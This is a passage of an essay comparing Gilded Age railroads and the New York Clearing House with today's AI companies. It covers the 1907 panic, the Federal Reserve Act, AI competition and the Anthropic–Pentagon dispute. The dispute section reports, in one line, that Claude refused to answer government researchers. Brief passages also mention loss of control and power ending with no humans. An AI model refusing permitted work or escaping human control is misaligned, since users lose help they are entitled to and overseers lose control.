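A further question is whether the large New York banks used the powers they had for the benefit of the whole system. Jon Moen and Ellis Tallman went through the association's loan records to find out how much each bank had borrowed. In 1907 the six largest were all national banks:

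| Bank | Certificates | Share of all certificates | Compared with the bank's cash reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| National City | $17.0 million | 17% | 42% |
| Chase National | $10.5 million | 10% | 72% |
| First National | $10.0 million | 10% | 52% |
| National Park | $9.7 million | 10% | 46% |
| National Bank of Commerce | $5.75 million | 6% | 21% |
| Hanover National | none | 0% | 0% |

Tallman and Moen at first concluded that the six big banks had supported the whole New York market, though perhaps without intending to, by borrowing more than they needed for themselves. Between late August and early December, the banks' cash fell by about $27 million, but they borrowed $53 million in certificates and increased their loans by more than $40 million. Some of these were broker loans that trust companies had wanted to get rid of.

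*Close but Not a Central Bank* is more sceptical. The six banks took out about 52 percent of the certificates, but they also had 52 percent of the members' capital and retained profits, so they did no more than their size would suggest. The banks that had paid out the most at the daily clearings also tended to borrow the most, as one would expect if each was covering its own shortage. Hanover National's president chaired the committee that decided to issue certificates, but the bank borrowed nothing, perhaps to avoid a conflict of interest.

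The later interpretation is more convincing, partly because the $27 million is a net figure that understates what the banks needed. By December, a good deal of gold had arrived to replace the cash that had gone out. In 1908, Maurice Muhleman estimated that the Treasury, gold imports and new banknotes brought New York's banks about $151 million between October 19 and the end of 1907. Their reserves still fell by $24 million, so about $175 million must have left. Compared with that outflow, $53 million of certificates for the six banks that held most of the country banks' deposits does not look excessive.

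The six banks' increase in lending is better evidence that they helped the market, since they could have cut their loans as banks had done in 1873 and 1893. But they also had business reasons to lend, because nearly a third of their own loans were to brokers and a collapse in share prices would have hurt the banks badly.

National banks also came out of the panic much stronger than their rivals. Between August and December 1907, deposits at New York's trust companies fell by 36 percent, or more than $200 million, while deposits at its national banks rose by nearly $70 million. A year later the national banks had almost 50 percent more in deposits than before the panic, and the trust companies had only 5 percent more. The people who decided whether to rescue trust companies therefore belonged to banks that could gain customers if the trust companies failed. This does not prove that the association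 turned the Knickerbocker away to weaken a competitor, and its members had reason to fear the consequences of a failure.

### Whether the panic called for a central bank

Industrial production fell by nearly 17 percent from 1907 to 1908, although part of that fall might have happened without the panic. Many New York bankers now concluded that private arrangements were no longer enough. The trust companies had shown that a panic could start outside the association's membership, and the large banks had found it expensive to supply cash to the whole country. The political scientist J. Lawrence Broz emphasises another motive, that a central bank would help New York's bankers compete for international business.

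Wicker disagrees that the system was beyond repair. He thinks the large banks already had enough power to stop panics but failed to use it well. Chicago provides some support for a smaller reform, admitting trust companies to the clearing-house. Its trust companies were already members and stayed fairly stable in 1907, though they were under less strain because the panic was centred on New York. The same reform in New York would probably have saved some trust companies, but it would not have changed the shortage of cash or who controlled the committee.

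### The Aldrich–Vreeland Act and the Pujo committee

Congress first tried a temporary measure modeled largely on the clearing-houses. The Aldrich–Vreeland Act of 1908 let national banks form "national currency associations". A member bank could pledge collateral other than federal bonds and receive extra banknotes, which looked almost the same as ordinary ones and could be handed to depositors. Bankers in each association still assessed the collateral, but the Secretary of the Treasury had to approve any issue of notes.

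James Cannon, the banker who had run the association's loan committee in 1907, had proposed something similar, except that banks would have used clearing-house certificates as collateral for the notes. Congress did not adopt that part of his plan. Congress also set up a National Monetary Commission to study permanent reform, and the commission published Cannon's book on clearing-houses and Sprague's history of the panics.

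A House subcommittee led by Arsène Pujo of Louisiana examined the power of the same institutions. Its report of February 1913 is best known for describing how a few New York financiers, Morgan above all, had gained control over much of the country's credit. It also criticised the New York Clearing House because it was unincorporated, could exclude or expel a bank without appeal to a court, and had fixed what members charged their customers for collecting out-of-town cheques. The committee recommended that national banks should belong only to incorporated clearing-houses, and that courts should be able to review decisions on membership.

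The charge for collecting cheques, which was unrelated to panics, shows why the Pujo committee worried about a body that could threaten banks with expulsion. Bankers could use that power to punish a member that offered its customers a better price, as well as to discipline a reckless one.

### What the Federal Reserve Act changed

Congress created new institutions instead of taking over the Clearing House. The Federal Reserve Act, which President Woodrow Wilson signed on December 23, 1913, set up twelve regional Reserve Banks and a Federal Reserve Board in Washington to supervise them. National banks had to join, while state banks and trust companies could choose whether to.

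A member that needed cash could take its customers' promissory notes to its Reserve Bank, much as it had once taken them to the loan committee. In return it now received either Federal Reserve notes, which were obligations of the United States government and could be paid to anyone, or a deposit that counted towards its legal reserve. Loan certificates had been neither government obligations nor part of a bank's legal reserve, and a bank could not pay them to just anyone. The Reserve Bank could also buy government bonds without waiting for a bank to apply for a loan. It had to hold gold equal to 40 percent of its notes in circulation, which limited how much money it could create.

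The change in authority was just as important. Under the original act, the Secretary of the Treasury and the Comptroller of the Currency sat on the Board with five members whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Board could review the interest rates that Reserve Banks charged and remove their officers. Depositors still had no direct vote on these decisions, but the people who made the largest ones now answered to officials whom voters could eventually replace. By the test of review, this power was no longer private in the way the Clearing House Committee's had been.

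### Public and private money in 1914

War broke out in Europe before the Reserve Banks had opened. On July 31, 1914, the New York Stock Exchange closed, with Treasury Secretary William McAdoo's support, to stop Europeans from selling their American shares and taking the proceeds home in gold. The closure also prevented New York's banks from raising money by calling in their loans to brokers. Many large New York banks would not have qualified for notes under the original terms of the Aldrich–Vreeland Act, so McAdoo persuaded Congress to loosen them.

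Banks then used both public and private emergency issues, as Jacobson and Tallman (2013), in *Liquidity Provision during the Crisis of 1914*, describe:

| | Aldrich–Vreeland notes | Clearing-house certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Issued in the whole country | $385.6 million | $211.8 million |
| Issued in New York City | $144.9 million | $124.7 million |
| Who borrowed them in New York | National banks | National banks, state banks and trust companies |
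| Annual charge | 3 percent at first, rising to 6 | 6 percent |
| Main use in New York | Cash for depositors and country banks | Settling debts at the Clearing House |

Public notes made up nearly two thirds of the national total. This time the banks did not suspend payments, and the money supply grew. In 1907 it had shrunk and stayed below its earlier level for nine months. Country banks could get notes from their own currency associations, so they had less need to withdraw money from New York banks.

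Some historians therefore treat the certificates of 1914 as a relic, and Wicker argues that no bank should have wanted them at twice the interest. Jacobson and Tallman disagree, pointing out that the two kinds of paper had different uses. The median denomination of the country's banknotes was $10, while that of New York's certificates was $20,000. National banks could borrow both. State banks and trust companies could get the notes only if they agreed to join the Federal Reserve, which most declined to do, so certificates were their main source of help. Several trust companies had joined the association by then, including the Lincoln Trust, which had suffered a run in 1907 and borrowed certificates in 1914.

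Jacobson and Tallman compared deposits at 74 New York institutions on August 1 and December 5. Deposits rose 15 percent at institutions that had borrowed only certificates, 9 percent at those that had borrowed only notes, and 5 percent at those that had borrowed neither. They fell 3 percent at national banks that had borrowed both. These figures are consistent with certificates having helped trust companies and state banks, but they do not prove it, because a bank's reasons for borrowing also affect its deposits. The banks that took both kinds of paper were probably under the most pressure.

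The crisis also complicates the case for the Federal Reserve. Friedman and Schwartz suggested that the 1908 act, as amended, had been enough to prevent a panic. Wicker thinks that if a crisis had tested it before 1913, Congress might never have created a central bank. However, the stock exchange stayed closed for months in 1914, so the emergency notes were not tested against a crash in share prices as well.

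### What stayed in bankers' hands

The Reserve Banks opened in November 1914, and the New York Clearing House cancelled the last of that year's certificates the same month. Bankers kept a large part in the new system, and a bank that wanted a loan still applied to an institution whose directors its competitors helped elect. Member banks owned the shares of their regional Reserve Bank, although the law limited their dividends to 6 percent, and they elected six of its nine directors. Three of those six could be bankers, and the other three had to come from commerce, farming or industry. The Board in Washington appointed the remaining directors.

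State banks and trust companies could stay outside the Federal Reserve System, as the Knickerbocker Trust Company had stayed outside the New York Clearing House. The Clearing House continued to settle its members' cheques each day, and its members still decided which banks could join.

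## How AI developers and their critics use this history

People arguing about AI often mention the Gilded Age or the railroads but seldom discuss freight rates or loan certificates. Some use the period to warn of what companies can become, and others to argue for a particular kind of regulation. Some, more hopefully, cite the later reforms as evidence that a democracy can take power back from private companies.

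### What Amodei and OpenAI have written

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei ranked the groups that might use very capable AI to seize power. He put AI companies fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admitted that this was awkward for him to say, as he is chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI companies own data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

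Amodei discussed the Gilded Age later in the essay, in a passage about wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of the country's annual output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at about $700 billion. He conceded in a note that this compares a stock of wealth with a yearly flow, but thought it a reasonable benchmark. He then imagined AI companies and their suppliers earning $3 trillion a year, which they could do by winning a quarter of a $60 trillion labour market and charging a fifth of what people cost. At ten times their revenue, the companies would be worth $30 trillion, and some of their owners would have trillions each.

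Rockefeller's 2 percent shows how rich he was, but not what he could make other people do. The "commission" that a Standard Oil affiliate collected on every barrel the Pennsylvania Railroad carried, including competitors' barrels, would have been better evidence of power. Amodei connects wealth with power by arguing that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people. If AI did their work, he argues, they would lose that leverage, and a few rich people could control government policy. This argument draws little on the Gilded Age, when the railroads needed huge numbers of workers and depended on farmers' freight for revenue.

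In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came closer to the idea of quasi-sovereign power. He wrote that companies have at times grown powerful enough to capture the state or take on some of its characteristics, citing the Gilded Age and the East India Company. He worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments, and wanted checks on both. The essay covers this history in one sentence and mentions neither railroads nor clearing-houses.

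In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, citing as a precedent that bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas an evaluator invited by the company is more like the clearing-house examiners of Chicago and St. Louis, who worked for the banks' own association. Amodei wants governments to require the other developers to admit evaluators, which would bring his plan closer to public supervision. By November he had made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

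Dean Ball of OpenAI writes for a blog on how free societies should adapt to AI, and his posts give his own views, not the company's. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) mentions the railroad once, as the technology that did most to create the modern corporation run by professional managers. He expects AI to change companies just as deeply. He also considers concentrated power the most serious long-run risk from AI, but for history on that subject he draws on James Madison and the other American founders, who tried to set one power against another.

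According to Abduramanov, a critic writing for the iLiberty Institute, an OpenAI policy paper offers two later periods of reform, the Progressive Era and the New Deal, as models because their programmes "helped modernize the social contract". The Progressive Era, roughly the 1890s to the 1920s, includes the Hepburn Act and the Federal Reserve Act. The New Deal was the economic and social reform programme of the 1930s.

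### Railroads as a warning about public money

In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (2025), the journalist Derek Thompson interviews the historian Richard White about the transcontinental railroads and adds his own notes on AI. White says the Pacific Railway Acts of 1862 and 1864 left the government with the risk and guaranteed the profits to private companies. He adds that experienced Eastern railroad men had calculated that the lines could not pay for themselves, and that the promoters who built them anyway created modern lobbying and more or less bought Congress.

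White also describes how the promoters issued bonds against their track, equipment, land grants and even future profits, sometimes receiving only $75 or $80 for a bond that required repayment of $100. A promoter could still get rich this way as long as somebody else was responsible for the debt.

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, used the same history to comment on a possible AI subsidy in *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (November 2025). The piece recounts that the railroads took low-interest government loans for thirty years and then issued private bonds secured on the same assets. The government "socialized the risks while the railroads privatized the rewards". The government did get special low rates for its own freight and passengers, but small towns with only one line had nothing to bargain with and got no such terms.

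Thompson himself supplied the developers' best reply. Washington paid for much of the transcontinental project from the start, whereas some of the world's richest companies were paying for most AI data centres out of their own earnings, so shareholders would bear most of the loss if the data centres turned out to be a mistake. But he added that borrowing for data centres had jumped in September and October 2025, and a company that depends on lenders has more reason to ask for a guarantee.

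The reply also doesn't address part of the warning. Most American railroads received no federal land, yet they could still overcharge a town that had no other line. An AI developer that had never taken public money could also have customers with no alternative.

Neither Thompson nor White has an evident stake in how governments treat AI companies, and neither does the political scientist Allison Stanger, who prefers the East India Company as a precedent. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, she argues that the company's commercial success gradually justified giving it new powers, and that AI companies are now using their technical skill to take on public functions by default. The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, which appears to be the same essay, adds that every gain in efficiency becomes a reason to hand over more, and that a process that once took generations now takes months. Its main example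 is Musk, who controlled a social network and a satellite service while his government cost-cutting team had access to official databases.

Stanger's argument would fit the clearing-houses better than the East India Company. The Crown granted the Company its powers in formal documents, whereas no one authorised the clearing-houses to issue small notes, and officials tolerated it. An AI company could answer that it sells software to a government that is free to stop buying. Whether the government can in practice stop depends on how many of its own staff still know how to do the work.

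### Different remedies from the same railroads

Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy on financial regulation, argues against breaking up the largest technology companies. It says that cloud computing and many AI functions, like the railroads, are efficient because of their scale, so splitting the companies would destroy real benefits along with the excess profits. It prefers a regulator modeled on the Interstate Commerce Commission, which it calls the successful solution to railroad monopoly. Such a regulator would also give the consultancy more to advise on.

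Calling the Commission "successful" is generous, because it did not have firm powers over both maximum rates and discrimination between places until 1910, twenty-three years after Congress created it. A company that dominated AI for that long before a regulator had firm powers over it could do a lot of damage.

Brookings draws the narrower lesson that competition requires nondiscriminatory access, so anyone who builds AI infrastructure with public support should have to let others use it on equal terms. This is the old duty of a common carrier, justified here by the subsidy.

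In June, Amodei drew on a different tradition, proposing to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei referred back to them when he explained how to rein in companies that become like states, but the proposals do not cover prices or how a developer treats its customers.

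Suppose two small companies sell contract-checking software that runs on the same developer's model. The developer charges one of them twice as much as the other, and the overcharged company would need a year to switch to another model. The remedies would help that company to different degrees.

| Remedy | Effect on the company that pays double |
|---|---|
| Equal access, as Brookings proposes | It could demand its competitor's terms, if the developer had received public support. Both might still pay too much. |
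| A regulator like the Interstate Commerce Commission | It could complain to a public body, which could judge the price and set a lower one. |
| Safety testing, as Amodei proposes | None, as long as the model passed its tests. |

Amodei could fairly reply that his proposals are meant to prevent disasters, and that an unsafe model could do far more harm than an unfair price. He also relies on checks such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission, and he wants the industry to find stronger ones. In January he suggested that companies also promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. The trust may well restrain a chief executive, but it is a private body that the company designed, so the overcharged customer could neither appeal to it nor vote for its members.

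Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier of AI, which research is permissible and what the rest of society can see. He considers railroads, oil, electricity and telecommunications the right analogies for AI. His complaint is closer than most to a charge of quasi-sovereign power, because it concerns decisions over outsiders rather than wealth. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools to businesses that build their own AI systems, so wider access would also benefit his business. The developers could answer that accepting a stranger's freight posed no risk to a railroad comparable to that of giving strangers access to powerful AI. Konwinski agrees that keeping powerful systems from bad actors is critical, but thinks the discussion has neglected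 who benefits from them.

Comparing AI to the railroads requires deciding which companies hold the railroads' position. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, finds that new AI applications appear constantly but depend on technologies controlled by an oligopoly. It presents this as a reason for antimonopoly regulation, partly because monopoly puts private power in few hands. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect AI developers to have less control. They argue that new frontier models become commodities within months, so the lasting gains will go to whoever controls the positions AI has to pass through before it is useful. They point out that the great railroad fortunes went to men who never built a locomotive.

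Manidis and Roberts are explaining where wealth will collect, but a shipper in Troy would have recognised the kind of position they describe from dealing with the railroads. A scarce position that others cannot avoid is a good investment for the same reason that it gives its owner power over them. If they are right, a regulator that watched only the AI developers might miss the firms that hold this power, much as one that watched only the locomotive builders would have missed the railroads.

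### Whether democracies recover control

OpenAI's references to the Progressive Era and the New Deal are the clearest example of using history to reassure people. In OpenAI's account, industrial companies became very powerful, government adapted, and most people ended up better off. OpenAI has a stake in this account because it presents reform as something that companies and governments can work out together.

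*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a critic's reply, argues that reform came from conflict. Factory owners used private armies to resist the labour laws of the 1930s, and nobody asked Standard Oil to convene the officials who broke it up. On this view, OpenAI is invoking a process that would have targeted it.

The railroads and banks fit neither account very well. Most railroads campaigned against the Hepburn Act, but the big ones supported the Elkins Act, and many New York bankers wanted a central bank after 1907. Companies tended to support the parts of reform that solved their own problems and to fight the parts that took decisions away from them.

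Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* applies something like this test to OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's paper proposes a public wealth fund to share the gains from AI, but it has little on antitrust or on who controls chips, data and cloud services. It is stronger on redistributing wealth after power has become concentrated than on preventing the concentration. Redistribution alone can leave that power in place, just as a railroad could have paid a generous tax to the federal government and still set Spokane's rates.

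Abduramanov objects from the opposite side. He counts the Federal Reserve among the Progressive Era's institutions and describes it as replacing competition among private banks with central control of the money supply. He leaves out the New York Clearing House, whose committee already made central decisions for the city's banks in a panic. Congress replaced one central body with another that answered at least partly to public officials. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance is similarly wary of OpenAI's promise of a "democratic process" for AI, and would leave most questions to families, churches and private businesses. OpenAI's version suits its own interests, and both objections suit people who want a smaller government.

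OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) offers a different reassurance, that competition between developers gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The railroads' record gives some reason to doubt this, since a town like St. Cloud could have two lines and still not benefit from their rivalry.

Others are reassured by the railroads' lasting benefits. CITP Blog's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that Iowa farmers paid freight charges but kept the gains from reaching larger markets, whichever financiers controlled the local line. Track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s. As the title suggests, AI may not repeat this pattern. Even in the railroad era, farming as a whole could gain while farmers around St. Cloud lost out to those with better freight rates.

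Amodei wrote that Rockefeller and the steel manufacturer Andrew Carnegie felt a strong obligation to give back to society, and he regretted that many rich people in technology no longer do. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Large gifts can do a great deal of good, but Rockefeller's gave independent refiners no say over the railroad rates they paid. Amodei also called for higher taxes and said that those who lead the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth.

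Ball gives a reason to doubt that democracies would recover control a second time. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to serve as soldiers and officials and to pay taxes, which gave the public bargaining power. If machines could fight, administer and produce the revenue, people might still vote but have little influence. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture he gave at Harvard, he imagines companies that run without human labour and owners who give up control because human involvement only slows the business down. Power might then end up with a few people, or with no humans at all.

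Ball's employer builds the technology he describes, and his argument about governments and machines could draw attention away from the company, although he writes that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy. Two months earlier, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, had complained that OpenAI worried too much about harm from private companies and too little about government. The institute saw the entanglement of government and industry as the most immediate danger.

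### What the speakers stand to gain

Critics have questioned Amodei's motives more than most, partly because of the timing of his essays. Quartz read the January essay as both a threat assessment and a statement of Anthropic's market position. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a public share sale when he called for slower progress in September. The sale was due in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes a reading of the essay as marketing for the share sale, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. He also quotes China's *Global Times*, which has an obvious interest of its own and accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

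Amodei can point to laws that Anthropic supported. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and he notes that both exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A law meant to shut out small competitors would be unlikely to exempt them. He also says that people warned him against criticising government policy, and that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. This shows that Anthropic could speak out and still grow in value, but it also makes the criticism weaker evidence of sacrifice.

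The mandatory testing he now proposes would apply to Anthropic, its largest rivals, and any newcomer that trained a large enough model to catch up with them. The established companies could bear the cost more easily than a newcomer.

Amodei's plan for developers to agree on limits to the pace of progress raises a harder question about whose interests it serves. He acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He also says that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Railroad managers made a similar request in the 1880s, when they asked Congress for pools that the courts would enforce. Legal pools would have solved a real problem for the railroads, but at the shippers' risk. Amodei has a better case than the managers did if unrestrained competition endangers the public as well as the companies.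 Anthropic also committed to admitting outside evaluators before anyone else had agreed to do so.

OpenAI makes the same argument from its own experience. It says it paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other developers were following similar standards. It now wants shared rules so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. The big railroads backed the Elkins Act's ban on rebates for much the same reason.

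## Whether the comparison with AI companies holds

The four tests used earlier for railroads and banks are a better check on the comparison than the speakers' interests, because a warning can be right even when it benefits the person who gives it. The tests are whether people can leave, whether the company has real discretion, whether governments normally decide the matter, and whether a public body can overturn the decision.

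### Whether customers have somewhere else to go

Frontier AI models resemble railroads in one way: training a model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose law review article on antimonopoly regulation was discussed earlier, think AI may therefore be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Narechania also expects the company with the most users to collect the most data, improve its model and attract still more users.

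Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject this. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers already compete hard.
2. Training costs are small compared with the market.
3. Followers can catch up cheaply.
4. Data from users no longer matters much to progress.
5. Models differ enough that no single one can serve everybody.

To support the claim about competition, Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. Prices also fell. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for o3 to read a million tokens, which are fragments of words, and later $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. But Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers were losing a lot of money. The trunk lines between Chicago and New York also fought rate wars before they agreed to stop,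 so low prices are weak evidence about later prices when investors are covering the losses. American law now forbids competitors to fix prices, a protection that Troy's merchants lacked for most of the Gilded Age.

The premise about training costs can be checked with Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for OpenAI: perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5, around $5 billion to answer users' questions, and more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Suppose these figures were for a whole market, and that answering the questions cost $5 billion in total however many developers shared the work. The table shows how much money the developers together would have left after both costs.

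| | Each spends $1 billion on training | Each spends $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| Two developers | $6 billion | nothing |
| Four developers | $4 billion | a loss of $8 billion |

Four developers can all make money if each has fixed costs of $1 billion, but the market can barely support two if each has fixed costs of $4 billion. The premise therefore depends on what counts as a fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib count a single training run and attribute the developers' losses mainly to research and growth. But a developer that stopped its research would soon fall behind, so it has to keep paying for research just as a railroad has to pay interest on its bonds. A growing market helps Goldstein and Salib's case, though. If revenue and the cost of answering queries both tripled, six developers could spend $4 billion each and break even.

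Goldstein and Salib's best evidence is about the companies that follow the leaders. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. GPT-4, a weaker model from the year before, had cost OpenAI over $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the cost of DeepSeek's research, and Goldstein and Salib answer that others can now reuse that research. They also say that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind the best closed ones.

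A model's quality also rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, which helps companies that trail the leader. If a model's error is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05, a company that uses a tenth as much compute as the leader has an error only 12 percent higher.

Goldstein and Salib ask what would have happened if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. A line that cost $10 million would have cost about $440,000 three years later, and a town like Troy might soon have had a second railroad. Their point holds for most customers, who can manage with a model that was the best six months ago, but it is weaker for a bank whose attackers have the newest model. Open models also exist only because developers choose to give them away. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, but a developer can decide not to release the next model.

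Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now because the most important improvements come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct ones. A developer therefore needs good problems more than it needs users. Their argument is fairly convincing for mathematics and programming, but they concede that data from people might matter again for work like an electrician's, which a model may have to learn by directing someone on the job.

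The last premise is that customers may pay for both Claude and ChatGPT because each is better at something. The same differences can also make it harder for a customer to switch, since a business that has built its product around how one model behaves has more to change.

The case against a natural monopoly in AI models is stronger than the case for one, at least on the evidence of 2025. But people can depend on a company even without a natural monopoly. The railroads themselves said that Chattanooga had more competing railroads than anywhere else in the South, yet it still paid higher rates than Nashville.

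The strongest reply to Goldstein and Salib is that they discuss only the models, while conceding that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated. A model that is free to download still needs expensive chips to run. Mihir Kshirsagar argues on CITP Blog that Microsoft, Amazon and Google are so closely tied to the leading developers that they can profit at several levels at once. The three companies can see from a customer's usage which products are succeeding and then launch their own. A railroad, by contrast, could not easily tell which farms were most profitable, and it seldom went into farming.

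Kshirsagar overstates the contrast between railroads and AI companies when he writes that railroads charged by weight and distance. They charged Troy and Spokane far more than distance could explain, and he notes that effective regulation came nearly two decades after the 1887 act. He is more convincing about the difference in what the supplier can see, since a miller in St. Cloud did not have to show the Northern Pacific how he made his flour.

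The American government's break with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long it takes to leave an AI company. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon still required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and set itself a deadline of September 30 to end its dealings with the company, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain*. A very rich customer with other suppliers available thus gave itself about seven months. Switching is expensive, but a wheat farmer served by one railroad could leave it only by giving up the farm.

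Most paying customers of AI developers can switch suppliers more easily than a shipper served by only one railroad could. People affected by a model that someone else chose are worse off than these customers. For example, if an employer uses a model to reject job applicants, an applicant cannot switch to another model.

### Who may use the most dangerous capabilities

Competition limits what a developer can charge but has much less effect on whom it agrees to serve. A model that finds security holes in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restrict who may use the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it gave the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

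Developers of restricted AI models usually decide whether someone gets access at all, which is closer to what the New York Clearing House did than to a railroad manager setting Spokane's rate. The Clearing House's loan committee judged whether a bank's assets were good enough to support loan certificates, and in 1907 the association refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust Company because it was not a member. The bankers had a respectable reason for refusing, as AI developers do.

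Suppose two hospitals each run their own software for patient records. An AI developer admits one to its restricted programme and turns the other away. The first hospital finds and repairs forty security holes in a month. Six months later, attackers get an open model that is just as good at finding holes, and the second hospital has had no time to prepare. Its patients bear the consequences of a decision by a company they may never have heard of.

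Requiring developers to serve everyone, as common carriers traditionally had to, would be a poor remedy here because attackers would also get access. The Aldrich–Vreeland Act of 1908 offers a better model, since it let bankers assess the collateral but required the Treasury Secretary to approve any notes. Similarly, a developer could keep assessing applicants while a public official heard appeals from those it refused. The difficulty is that the official would need enough technical knowledge to overrule the developer with confidence.

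This discretion has limits. A hospital that one developer refuses can ask another, as long as the two do not apply the same rules. And if open models are only about six months behind, each restriction soon loses its effect. By then the developer has a new model and must decide again whom to serve, so its power can last even though each restriction is temporary. The choice of whom to serve meets the test of discretion most clearly of all the decisions frontier developers make, and it has little to do with price.

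### The Pentagon dispute

Bodin counted the power to make war and peace among the marks of sovereignty. In 2026 Anthropic and the American government disputed the terms on which the military could use AI.

Neither side disputes the main facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing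 them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered all agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

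The government argues that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote that military authority did not belong to "a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. According to WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the restrictions forbade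 nothing the Department wanted to do, and the dispute was about who decides.

Anthropic accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. It repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its reputation for safety, but its answer to the spokesman is fair: a customer with no interest in doing something loses little by promising not to do it.

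The government had used two statutes against Anthropic, and two courts reached different results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
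| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion from the Department's contracts lawful, by two judges to one |

The appeals court thought a supplier could be a risk without meaning harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the California court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

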